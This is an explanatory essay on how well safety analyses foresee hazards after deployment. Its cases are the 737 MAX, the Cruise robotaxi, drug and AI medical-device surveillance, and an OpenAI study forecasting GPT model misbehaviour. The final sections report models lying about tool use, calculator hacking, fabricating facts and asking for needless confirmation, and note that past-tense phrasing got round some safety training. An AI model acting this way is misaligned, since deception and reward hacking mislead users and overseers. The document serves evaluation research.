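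Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019. On both flights, the left sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gave a reading that was far too high. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) then pushed the nose down. A false reading from one sensor was enough to activate MCAS, and if a pilot corrected the movement while the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

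Boeing's analysis also listed this hazard, as "uncommanded MCAS" activation up to the largest movement the software could make. Boeing rated it "major", the second lowest of four grades. The grade determines how much protection the design must have.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that this grade depended on how Boeing assumed pilots would respond. Boeing had pilots fly an engineering simulator that moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, as MCAS would. The trim wheel turned, the control column became heavier and the nose dropped. Boeing concluded that a crew would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the standard procedure, which includes switching off the electric trim. FAA guidance allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would act immediately.

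The simulator tests reproduced the effect of the fault but not the false reading that caused it. In flight, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake, which normally warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Neither the simulator tests nor the safety assessment covered how crews would react to all of this at once.

Three crews faced the fault, and each responded differently. On the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the crash, the captain eventually switched off the electric trim, and the crew completed the flight safely. The crew of flight 610 countered MCAS more than 20 times but didn't fully counter its last few movements. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the electric trim while the aircraft was still out of balance, and the flight data suggest that the switches were on again shortly before the crash. Boeing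 had no good evidence that pilots could reliably respond as it expected, though it was possible for them to do so.

Boeing had also changed the system during development. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes how MCAS began as a function for high-speed turns and how Boeing extended it to low speeds during flight tests. The reviewers found no documented safety analysis of the software after that revision. According to the NTSB, pilots did reassess the hazard in a simulator after the change and kept its grade. Both accounts can be true, because confirming a grade takes much less work than analysing a system again.

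Boeing also missed the problem because it tended to analyse the worst case. Its engineers had already classified a complete failure of one of the two sensors, combined with a false reading from the other, as catastrophic, so they didn't update the analysis when they added MCAS. They never separately examined a single false reading, which seemed less serious. That fault was more likely, because only one sensor had to go wrong, and with MCAS it could bring down the aircraft.

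Several people who might have questioned the original safety analysis of MCAS didn't know enough to do so. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing's engineers didn't regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already had a version of it. The FAA at first retained approval of the MCAS safety documents, then delegated it to Boeing. The description of MCAS was removed from the draft operating manual, so the FAA board that assesses pilot training wasn't fully aware of the system.

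The 737 MAX is also mainly a case of misjudgement, but the reviewers conclude that Boeing's design process had not identified all the hazards of MCAS. As with the Wisconsin pumps, whether Boeing foresaw the crashes depends on how specific an entry has to be to count. The list included "uncommanded MCAS" but not "one false reading activates MCAS repeatedly while other alarms distract the crew". Extending MCAS to low speeds created part of the danger, but Boeing did this before the aircraft entered service, so another analysis could still have caught it.

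The hazard was known before the second crash, so failure to identify it can't explain that crash. On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add a warning to the flight manual about what a false reading could do and how to respond. The Ethiopian crew had an official description of the hazard that the Lion Air crew had lacked, but their aircraft still crashed, because the remedy still relied on the pilots. The NTSB later recommended that Boeing reassess every case in which it had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, this time taking into account all the alerts that might sound together.

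### The Cruise robotaxi

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her at about 19 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it moved again and dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

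The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian 20 feet moved because of a safety feature, which was supposed to make the car pull over after a minor collision so that it didn't block traffic. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the technical investigation by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired. The software had lost track of where the woman was, wrongly identified which part of the car had hit her and got the car's own position wrong.

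Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the sequence in more detail. Nearly five seconds before the car hit the woman, its software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could lead to a collision, but it did not account for a collision between them. When she entered the car's lane, the car was 21.5 feet away and could have avoided her by braking immediately, but it began to respond about half a second later. After the car ran over her, her feet and lower legs stayed visible in its left camera, but it classified the event as a side impact and pulled over.

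The car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Her body was holding the car back, which made a wheel spin. The software treated this as a loss of traction and stopped the car, still without recognising that anyone was underneath. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds and could see and hear what was happening, but the car was already moving.

According to Koopman, Exponent found no hardware or software fault. This resembles the car with the push-button ignition, where every part works but the driver still can't stop the engine. The software wrongly issued a command to pull over because its model of the situation was incorrect. An STPA team would probably have asked when pulling over could be dangerous, though it might not have thought of a person under the car.

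It is unclear whether anyone at Cruise had thought of this hazard before the crash. Exponent excluded safety engineering practices from its investigation, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, left the company's safety processes to people with technical expertise. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, mostly to establish what Cruise had told regulators about the dragging. Cruise's staff may have missed the hazard, considered it too rare to matter, or listed it and assumed that the collision sensors would deal with it. Finding out which would require the company's hazard log from before October 2023.

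Some employees dismissed the idea that the car should have tracked the woman in such a crash, in phrases such as "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence was unusual, but driving off with someone under a vehicle is a familiar danger, and Koopman argues that a driverless car has to respond reasonably to most dangers that others create. Engineers could have tested for this danger without millions of miles of driving, by putting a dummy under a stationary car and checking whether the car tried to move.

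A later recall involved a far more ordinary situation. In December 2025 Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles because they sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. American traffic law generally forbids this, so the hazard was foreseeable. The cars probably handled the situation correctly in most tests and failed in variations that the tests rarely included, but only Waymo's test records could confirm this.

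### Spacecraft and fuel depots

Famous accidents are a poor sample of the problems that appear after deployment. Robyn Lutz and Carmen Mikulski of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory studied a much broader set in *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations* (2004), which covers nearly 200 safety-critical anomalies that operators had reported on seven spacecraft in flight. An anomaly here is any behaviour the operators didn't expect, and most never become accidents. For each one, Lutz and Mikulski recorded what the spacecraft was doing, what triggered the anomaly, which part of the system engineers changed in response and what kind of change they made.

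Rare events, worn hardware and difficulty getting data to where it was needed caused more of the anomalies than the researchers had expected. Many anomalies revealed an unwritten requirement that the software had needed all along. Others led engineers to change documents or operating procedures. In an earlier study of three spacecraft, Lutz and Mikulski found that engineers who changed requirements after launch were mostly adding new ones, to handle rare events or to compensate for hardware that had failed or underperformed. They were seldom correcting a mistaken requirement.

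The spacecraft therefore look different from the 787 and the 737 MAX, probably partly because of time in service. A spacecraft may fly for many years, and its engineers can't replace an ageing part, so they have to change the software. The accidents on the two Boeing aircraft happened within about two years of entering service, before much could wear out or working habits could drift as Rasmussen described. Accidents soon after deployment tend to come from the original design, so a collection of them makes later changes seem less important than they are.

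Nicola Paltrinieri and other chemical engineers have studied what they call "atypical" accidents, which ordinary hazard identification leaves out because they differ from what analysts expect to go wrong. One of their main examples is the accident at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, in December 2005. A petrol tank overflowed because its gauge had stuck and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow didn't work. The petrol formed a large vapour cloud, which exploded and injured more than 40 people.

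Safety planners had treated a large pool of burning fuel as the worst credible accident at such a depot. They didn't expect petrol vapour in the open air to explode with such force. Similar explosions had already happened at other fuel depots, including one in Newark, New Jersey, in 1983, so a checklist based on past accidents, like the Danish team's, might have included the hazard.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

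Investigators read a safety analysis because something went wrong, so they rarely examine one that worked. Like the hospitals' incident reports, accident reports therefore leave out the hazards that people dealt with successfully. For example, Boeing identified that overcharging could set the 787's battery on fire and built in protection against it. Any fires that protection prevented would not appear in an accident report.

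For the same reason, it is hard to tell which warning signs matter. Boeing relied on one nail test, which seems reckless now. Some of the many other assumptions in an aircraft's safety assessment may have had equally thin support and turned out to be true. If 200 assumptions each depended on one test and two proved false, 99 percent of them would have been true. That error rate would still be unacceptable for a battery fire, but it would change what a regulator should conclude about single tests in general. Finding the actual rate would require checking a sample of assumptions from aircraft that never had an accident.

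Hindsight also affects some of the investigators' claims more than others. The nail tests are good evidence that Boeing could have discovered that heat spreads between cells, because anyone can repeat them and the results don't depend on knowing about the later fire. The 2009 safety assessment is good evidence of which hazards Boeing had listed. It is much harder to know what people would have done with better information. The NTSB writes that reviewers would likely have demanded more tests or a safer design if Boeing had accounted for heat spreading between cells. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes that closer FAA involvement would likely have made MCAS safer. Both judgements are plausible, but the same FAA reviewers had already approved the battery despite their own agency's warning about thermal runaway.

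## Medicines, medical devices and clinical AI after approval

Drug regulators publish every approval, so researchers can take all the medicines approved in a given decade, follow them for years and count how many developed safety problems. Accident reports don't allow such a count because they leave out the products that never failed. Researchers rely on post-market surveillance, the collection of safety reports about a product after it is approved and sold.

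### What a trial can show before approval

Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013), in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, counted the participants in pre-approval clinical trials of 200 medicines that the European Union approved between 2000 and 2010. Before approval, a median of 1,708 people had taken at least one dose of a standard medicine. The median was 438 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases.

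If none of 1,708 people who take a medicine suffers a particular harm, the true rate of that harm could still be as high as about one in 570, by the rule of three. If a million people then took the medicine, more than 1,700 of them could suffer that harm.

That calculation works for harms so unusual that a single case would raise suspicion. An increase in a common illness is harder to detect, because some patients would have become ill anyway. Duijnhoven and colleagues give the example of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug. A 2007 analysis that pooled many trials found heart attacks in about 36 of every 10,000 patients who didn't take the drug, and estimated that taking it raised the odds by 43 percent. In a group of 1,708 patients, that means about nine heart attacks instead of six, a difference that chance could easily produce. A trial would need about 60,000 patients to detect the effect reliably.

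Trials are also short. For medicines that people take for years, an international guideline recommends studying at least 300 patients for six months and 100 for a year. Of the 84 such medicines that Duijnhoven and colleagues examined, 49 had been tested for a full year in fewer than 1,000 patients. A harm that takes three years to develop would not appear in a one-year trial, however many patients it included.

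Trials also often exclude people with several illnesses, and trial staff usually monitor participants more closely than an ordinary clinic would. After approval, a doctor may prescribe the drug to an 85-year-old with weak kidneys who takes six other medicines. Researchers would learn little about the risks to her from a larger trial of healthier patients.

Duijnhoven and colleagues want companies to study 1,000 to 1,500 patients long term before approval. They accept that trials large enough to establish long-term safety would be expensive and delay treatments, and that studies after approval may be more suitable.

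### How many new drugs run into trouble

Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms) that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 through 2010. They counted safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most prominent warnings on a US drug label) and FDA safety communications after approval. Healio's *Almost one-third of FDA-approved therapeutics had postmarket safety events* (2017) reports three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications over a median follow-up of 11.7 years.

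These events affected 71 of the 222 products, or 32 percent, according to KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety Actions* (2017). The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Two of the three withdrawn drugs, the anti-inflammatory Bextra and the bowel drug Zelnorm, carried a risk to the heart and blood vessels. The third, the psoriasis drug Raptiva, raised the risk of a rare and fatal brain infection.

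Some groups of products had more events than others:

| Group | Rate of events compared with other products | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric drugs | 3.8 times | 1.8 to 8.1 |
| Accelerated approval | 2.2 times | 1.2 to 4.2 |
| Biologics | 1.9 times | 1.1 to 3.5 |
| Approved close to the FDA's deadline | 1.9 times | 1.2 to 3.1 |
| Reviewed in under 200 days | 0.5 times | 0.2 to 0.9 |

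The FDA grants accelerated approval on indirect evidence of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The drugs with the quickest reviews had the fewest safety events, so haste doesn't seem to be why regulators miss hazards. Downing's team suggested that this is because some applications contain clearer evidence of safety. Accelerated approval also requires the company to keep studying the drug, which may reveal harms that would have gone unnoticed in another product.

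*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed 560 products approved from 2001 through 2019 and found safety actions for 130 of them, or 23 percent, a lower share than in the earlier count. The study examined whether a 2007 law that gave the FDA more power to monitor drugs had made a difference. Within five years of approval, the FDA had acted on 21 percent of the products from before the law took effect and 14 percent of those from after it, a difference that chance could explain. Among the products with an action in those five years, the median time from approval to action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. This is consistent with surveillance finding problems sooner, though the products had also changed.

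### When a warning is not a missed hazard

The share of new drugs with a safety event depends on which events are counted, which is one reason that a share of one third doesn't mean regulators missed a hazard in a third of new drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs, of which 69 percent had some safety action if new warnings in the ordinary label are counted, but only 12 percent gained a new boxed warning. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* likewise reports 69 percent for any safety change to the label and 14.5 percent for serious ones.

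Second, a new warning may concern a known hazard. Of the 31 orphan drugs with a serious change, 23 already had a boxed warning, which the FDA then strengthened. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* (Hagan, Ender and colleagues, 2021) traced 19 boxed warnings that the FDA added to antibody drugs after approval. For 14 of them, the label had already carried a milder warning about the same danger, typically for more than three years. These hazards look more like ones that somebody had listed but rated too low, or that new evidence showed to be worse than expected. But the FDA may also have added some of the milder warnings after approval, so 14 out of 19 can't be taken as the share of hazards foreseen before approval.

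The other five boxed warnings had no such precursor. One warned that natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis and Crohn's disease, could lead to progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), the same brain infection that ended sales of Raptiva. Hagan and colleagues call this risk highly unexpected and perhaps unpredictable. Afterwards, regulators watched for PML in related drugs. When ocrelizumab, another multiple sclerosis drug, reached the market in 2017, its label warned of PML even though no patient in its trials had developed it.

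Third, an event is a regulator's decision, and regulators disagree. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* compares how regulators in four countries handled 53 medicines that had at least one safety communication or withdrawal. The French regulator issued communications for 50 of the medicines and the Spanish regulator for 21. A regulator can also reverse its own decision. The FDA restricted rosiglitazone after the heart attack findings, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013, when a new review of a large trial did not confirm the risk.

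The European Medicines Agency publishes its pre-approval reviews, which show whether regulators had foreseen a medicine's later safety problems. Among 184 medicines approved from 2001 to 2010, 66 different safety problems later led to warnings or withdrawals in four European countries. The agency had raised a matching concern before approval about 15 of them, or 23 percent.

This is far below the roughly two thirds in the hospital studies, but the figures measure different things. Hospital staff reported every kind of incident, including familiar ones, whereas a regulator has little reason to send doctors a new warning about a side effect already on the label. Counting only new warnings therefore leaves out many hazards the agency foresaw. The published reviews may also omit concerns the company recorded privately.

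The agency's concerns were only weakly related to which medicines later proved risky. Of the medicines about which it had raised at least one concern, 32 percent later received a warning or were withdrawn, compared with 24 percent of the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Downing's study didn't compare the safety events with earlier concerns. Downing told Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, that the study could not show whether the "right number" of safety events were being detected. Some harms are never reported to the FDA, whose reporting system is mostly voluntary.

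### Recalls of devices that use AI

Unlike drugs, most AI medical devices reach the US market through a route called 510(k). *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that this route requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker does not have to follow patients to see whether the device works. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found reports of clinical performance studies for only half of the devices. For another quarter, the documents stated that no such study had been done.

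*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices to the FDA's recall records. In a recall, the maker corrects a product or removes it from use. The study found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3 percent). The makers attributed 109 of the recalls to errors in diagnosis or measurement.

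About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the proportion for all 510(k) devices. Because one device can have many recalls, the share of devices with a first recall is also useful. This was an estimated 3.4 percent in the first year after clearance, another 3.1 percent over the next two years, and 1.7 percent over the two years after that. The risk of a first recall was therefore highest in the first year, which suggests that many of the faults were present at clearance and that real use exposed them quickly.

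Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues wonder whether investors pressure these companies to launch early.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt both explanations. The researchers followed 903 devices until August 2024 and found that makers had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. Makers recalled 12.1 percent of the devices that combined software with a machine, but only 2.1 percent of those that were software alone. Some of the recalls may therefore have concerned a scanner's hardware rather than its AI. Large listed companies probably make many of these machines, which could partly explain the companies' poor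 record.

In this newer study, makers recalled 2.6 percent of the devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8 percent of those without one. Most of the gap disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences. For a typical device with no earlier safety reports, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7 percent with a study and 4.9 percent without. If the documents didn't make clear whether there had been a study, the hazard of recall was 1.39 times as high, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no effect. Ren and colleagues nevertheless present missing information as one of the most significant factors. They set a fairly low bar, counting a factor as raising the risk if their model gave at least an 80 percent probability that it did.

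Safety reports described 31 devices as having "usage" problems, meaning that people hadn't used the product as its maker expected, and makers recalled 12 of them. Testing software on stored scans can't reveal this kind of problem, because nobody uses the device during the test. The link between usage problems and recalls is uncertain, though, because some of the reports were makers' own notices about corrections and may describe the recall itself.

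### The Epic sepsis model

Recall counts omit devices that work badly but are never recalled, and software that never needed clearance. A well-known example is a model that Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released in 2018 to score each patient's risk of sepsis. In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

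Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations. The AUROC was 0.63, and the model missed 67 percent of sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18 percent of all hospitalisations (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026, *RISED*). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUROCs elsewhere ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic's figures were thus achievable in some hospitals but were a poor guide to how the model would perform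 in any particular hospital.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons. One is that the model used antibiotic prescriptions as a predictor. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics already suspects an infection, so this predictor improves the model's score on old records without giving the doctor new information. Another is that Epic had tested the model against a definition of sepsis that wasn't based on patients' clinical condition.

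Epic released a second version in 2022. It trains on each hospital's own records and uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes. Epic's own tests at three sites gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues then evaluated it in live use at four health systems, over 227,091 patient encounters. They set the alert threshold in each place so that the model would catch 60 percent of the sepsis cases they included:

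| Health system | AUROC | Score needed for an alert | Alerted patients who developed sepsis | Median warning before doctors acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 3.2 hours |

This time the developer's figures were a good guide. The first version, which ran in the background on the same patients, scored only 0.65 to 0.84. Correcting known faults and training on local data seem to have made the model much better at ranking patients.

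Even with a good AUROC, the model produces many false alarms because sepsis is uncommon. Of every 1,000 encounters at Michigan, about 41 involved sepsis. The model flagged 25 of those, along with about 163 of the other 959, so roughly seven out of eight flagged patients did not develop sepsis. The alert threshold also varied so much between hospitals that one using Emory's score of 37 could have missed many of the cases Michigan caught at 14.

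The 60 percent figure excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within their first hour, before a blood count was available. At Michigan these patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases, so the model gave advance warning in about 42 percent of all cases. Doctors may have needed less help with patients who were so ill on arrival, but a hospital that expected the model to catch 60 percent of all its sepsis cases would be expecting too much.

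By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version, and more than 100 still used the first. The hazard in the first version had already been identified, as its failure to detect sepsis at Michigan had been public for four years.

Hospitals could learn much of this before relying on a model. After the switch, the four health systems kept calculating the old model's scores without showing them to doctors. A hospital can do the same with a new model for a few months to test it on current local patients before any alert affects their care. This test would not show how doctors and nurses respond to the alerts, and they may pay less attention after repeated false alarms.

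### Retinal screening in Thailand

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, performed about as well as specialists on stored photographs, including some from Thailand. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google then studied its use in 11 Thai clinics and published their findings in 2020. The system had problems in use, but accuracy was not the main one.

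Nurses there photographed patients' eyes, often in rooms they couldn't darken properly, and some pictures came out blurred or dim. The system rejected about a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong, and this could mean a long journey and a day off work. Slow internet connections also held up the queue, because the clinics had to upload each photograph.

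An accuracy figure covers only the images that a system grades. If a system detects 90 percent of the disease in those images but rejects 21 percent of all images, it detects only about 71 percent of the disease on the first visit, assuming it rejects healthy and diseased eyes equally often. Detecting disease in patients whose images were rejected depends on whether they return for a second visit.

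The developers evidently anticipated poor images, since they designed the system to reject them rather than risk a wrong diagnosis. This was sensible, but it created extra work for nurses and extra journeys for patients. Taking a camera to a clinic before the launch would probably have revealed the lighting problem within a day.

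## Predictions of AI model behaviour checked against production

Google's eye-screening system did well on stored photographs but ran into trouble in the clinics. Similarly, a general-purpose AI model's performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evaluation gap" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

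They give three reasons. First, many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) don't measure the ability they are meant to measure. For example, a model can often answer a multiple-choice question correctly by using a shortcut. Second, even a sound benchmark may not reliably predict how a model behaves with real users. In one study, researchers adjusted models to sound warmer. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. Third, people use these models in so many ways that testers cannot anticipate every failure. For example, putting a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get round some models' safety training.

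These examples show that the gap exists, but not how wide it is. To measure the gap, a developer has to record how often it expects a model to misbehave before releasing it, then count how often the model misbehaves after release. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI.

### How deployment simulation works

Their method, deployment simulation, gives a new model the openings of real conversations that people had with an older one:

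1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the older model. Choose one of the user's messages in each and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
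5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 in January to look up a train time. GPT-5.4 answers the same message before its release in March, and a grader checks whether GPT-5.4 only pretended to search. The simulation stops after one reply, so it doesn't show what the user would have written next. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

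Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or text that encourages emotional dependence, and the other nine mostly concerned misaligned behaviour, such as lying about a tool's output. They left out business accounts, the coding agent Codex, other companies' software built on the models, and any conversation with an attached file, so the results describe fairly ordinary chat.

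An AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded both the simulated and the real replies. Using the same grader makes the comparison fair, but if it misses some kind of deception in both sets, the forecast can match the measured rate while both are far too low. For misaligned behaviour, the grader also reads the model's written reasoning, where future models may reveal less of their intent.

The simulation was compared with two baselines for predicting how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave. One was a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already uses in deciding whether to launch a model. The other was the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did. The difficult prompts are a rather weak baseline for predicting rates, because OpenAI built them from cases that its earlier models had handled badly. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.4 system card, the safety document published with the model,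 that the error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic.

### Predicting a rise or a fall

Before a launch, a developer mainly wants to know which problems will get worse. Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with the difficult prompts in 27 cases, covering nine kinds of disallowed content across three changes of model. In 13 of these cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92 percent), while the difficult prompts did so in seven (54 percent).

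The simulation's lead is somewhat less impressive than those percentages suggest, because three of the six errors with the difficult prompts had the same cause. All three concerned extremism, where every model had passed every prompt, so the scores couldn't predict a change in either direction. The extremism prompts had become too easy, which is a weakness of the test. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of the ten remaining cases and the difficult prompts in seven.

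The developer also can't know in advance which rates will change by a factor of at least 1.5. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times. The simulation therefore seems good at detecting large changes, but a predicted rise in one category could easily be noise.

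### Predicting the rate

Williams and colleagues also compared forecast and actual rates for all 20 categories in GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

However, some misbehaviours are always common and others always rare, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5 either way. The two forecasts differ mainly in which categories they get wrong:

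| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

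The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate. The rate more than tripled between the two models, which nobody could have predicted from GPT-5.2's record. But the forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, and would have led OpenAI to expect the problem almost to disappear when in fact it tripled. Forecasts were too low in 12 of the 20 categories, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety test.

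To decide whether the simulation beat its rivals, Williams and colleagues used a penalty that they had chosen in advance. If the forecast rate is p and the misbehaviour occurs K times in N replies, then:

Penalty = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

The penalty is smallest when p equals the real rate, K/N. On this measure, the simulation did not predict better than assuming that nothing changes. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two forecasts were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur by chance 66 percent of the time.

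That result depends heavily on which misbehaviours are included, because common ones make up most of the penalty. The difference between the two forecasts for fabricated facts counts about 70 times as much as the difference for extremism. The simulation would have beaten the other forecast if fabricated facts were excluded, but done much worse than it if lying about tools were excluded. The penalty is also not weighted by severity, though a few extra replies that praise terrorists may matter more than many invented dates.

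The timing of the forecasts complicates matters further. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. It then found two mistakes in the figures for the rival forecasts and corrected them:

| Version | p-value against "nothing changes" | p-value against the difficult prompts |
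|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before anyone saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

One of the mistakes was that someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268. Correcting that number alone apparently moved the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66. The team published both corrections even though they made the simulation look worse. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that the final 0.047 can't count as confirmation, because they had already seen the outcomes. The only forecasts for GPT-5.4 that existed before deployment were those of 6 March, and they did not clearly beat either rival.

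A developer could still reasonably prefer the simulation to using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4. Many of the two models' rates were close, so assuming no change often worked well, but that assumption can never predict a change. The simulation gave the better estimate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users start to write different things to the new model, or because the test environment differs from the real product. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate these causes by running the simulation again on conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. The total error is then the product of two fractions:

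Forecast ÷ real rate = (simulation on old conversations ÷ simulation on new conversations) × (simulation on new conversations ÷ real rate)

The fraction comparing the two simulations measures the effect of the change in users' prompts, because both simulations use the same model and test environment. The fraction comparing a simulation with the real rate measures the effect of the test environment, because the model and the prompts are the same. Sometimes one error raises the prediction and the other lowers it, so they partly cancel.

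The test environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, so the environment must have accounted for a factor of at least eight. The team suspects the main problem was that the tests ran the model through different software from that used to serve ChatGPT users. It has since addressed this, but the paper doesn't report a new ChatGPT forecast that would show how much the change helped.

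The small error from users' prompts is also encouraging, but it is limited evidence because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were versions of the same product, released a few months apart. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence that the method works when a model's capabilities change sharply. Suppose OpenAI gave a new model access to its users' email. The old conversations would contain few requests to tidy an inbox, so replaying them would not show how often the model deletes the wrong message.

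The comparison also covered a short period, from one week to three weeks after release. Rates varied from week to week even for the same model, and for a typical category they varied more than they did between one model and the next. Some of this variation may be because OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions. A forecast that is accurate in the second week may be wrong by the sixth month, when people have found new uses for the model.

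### Finding a new kind of misbehaviour

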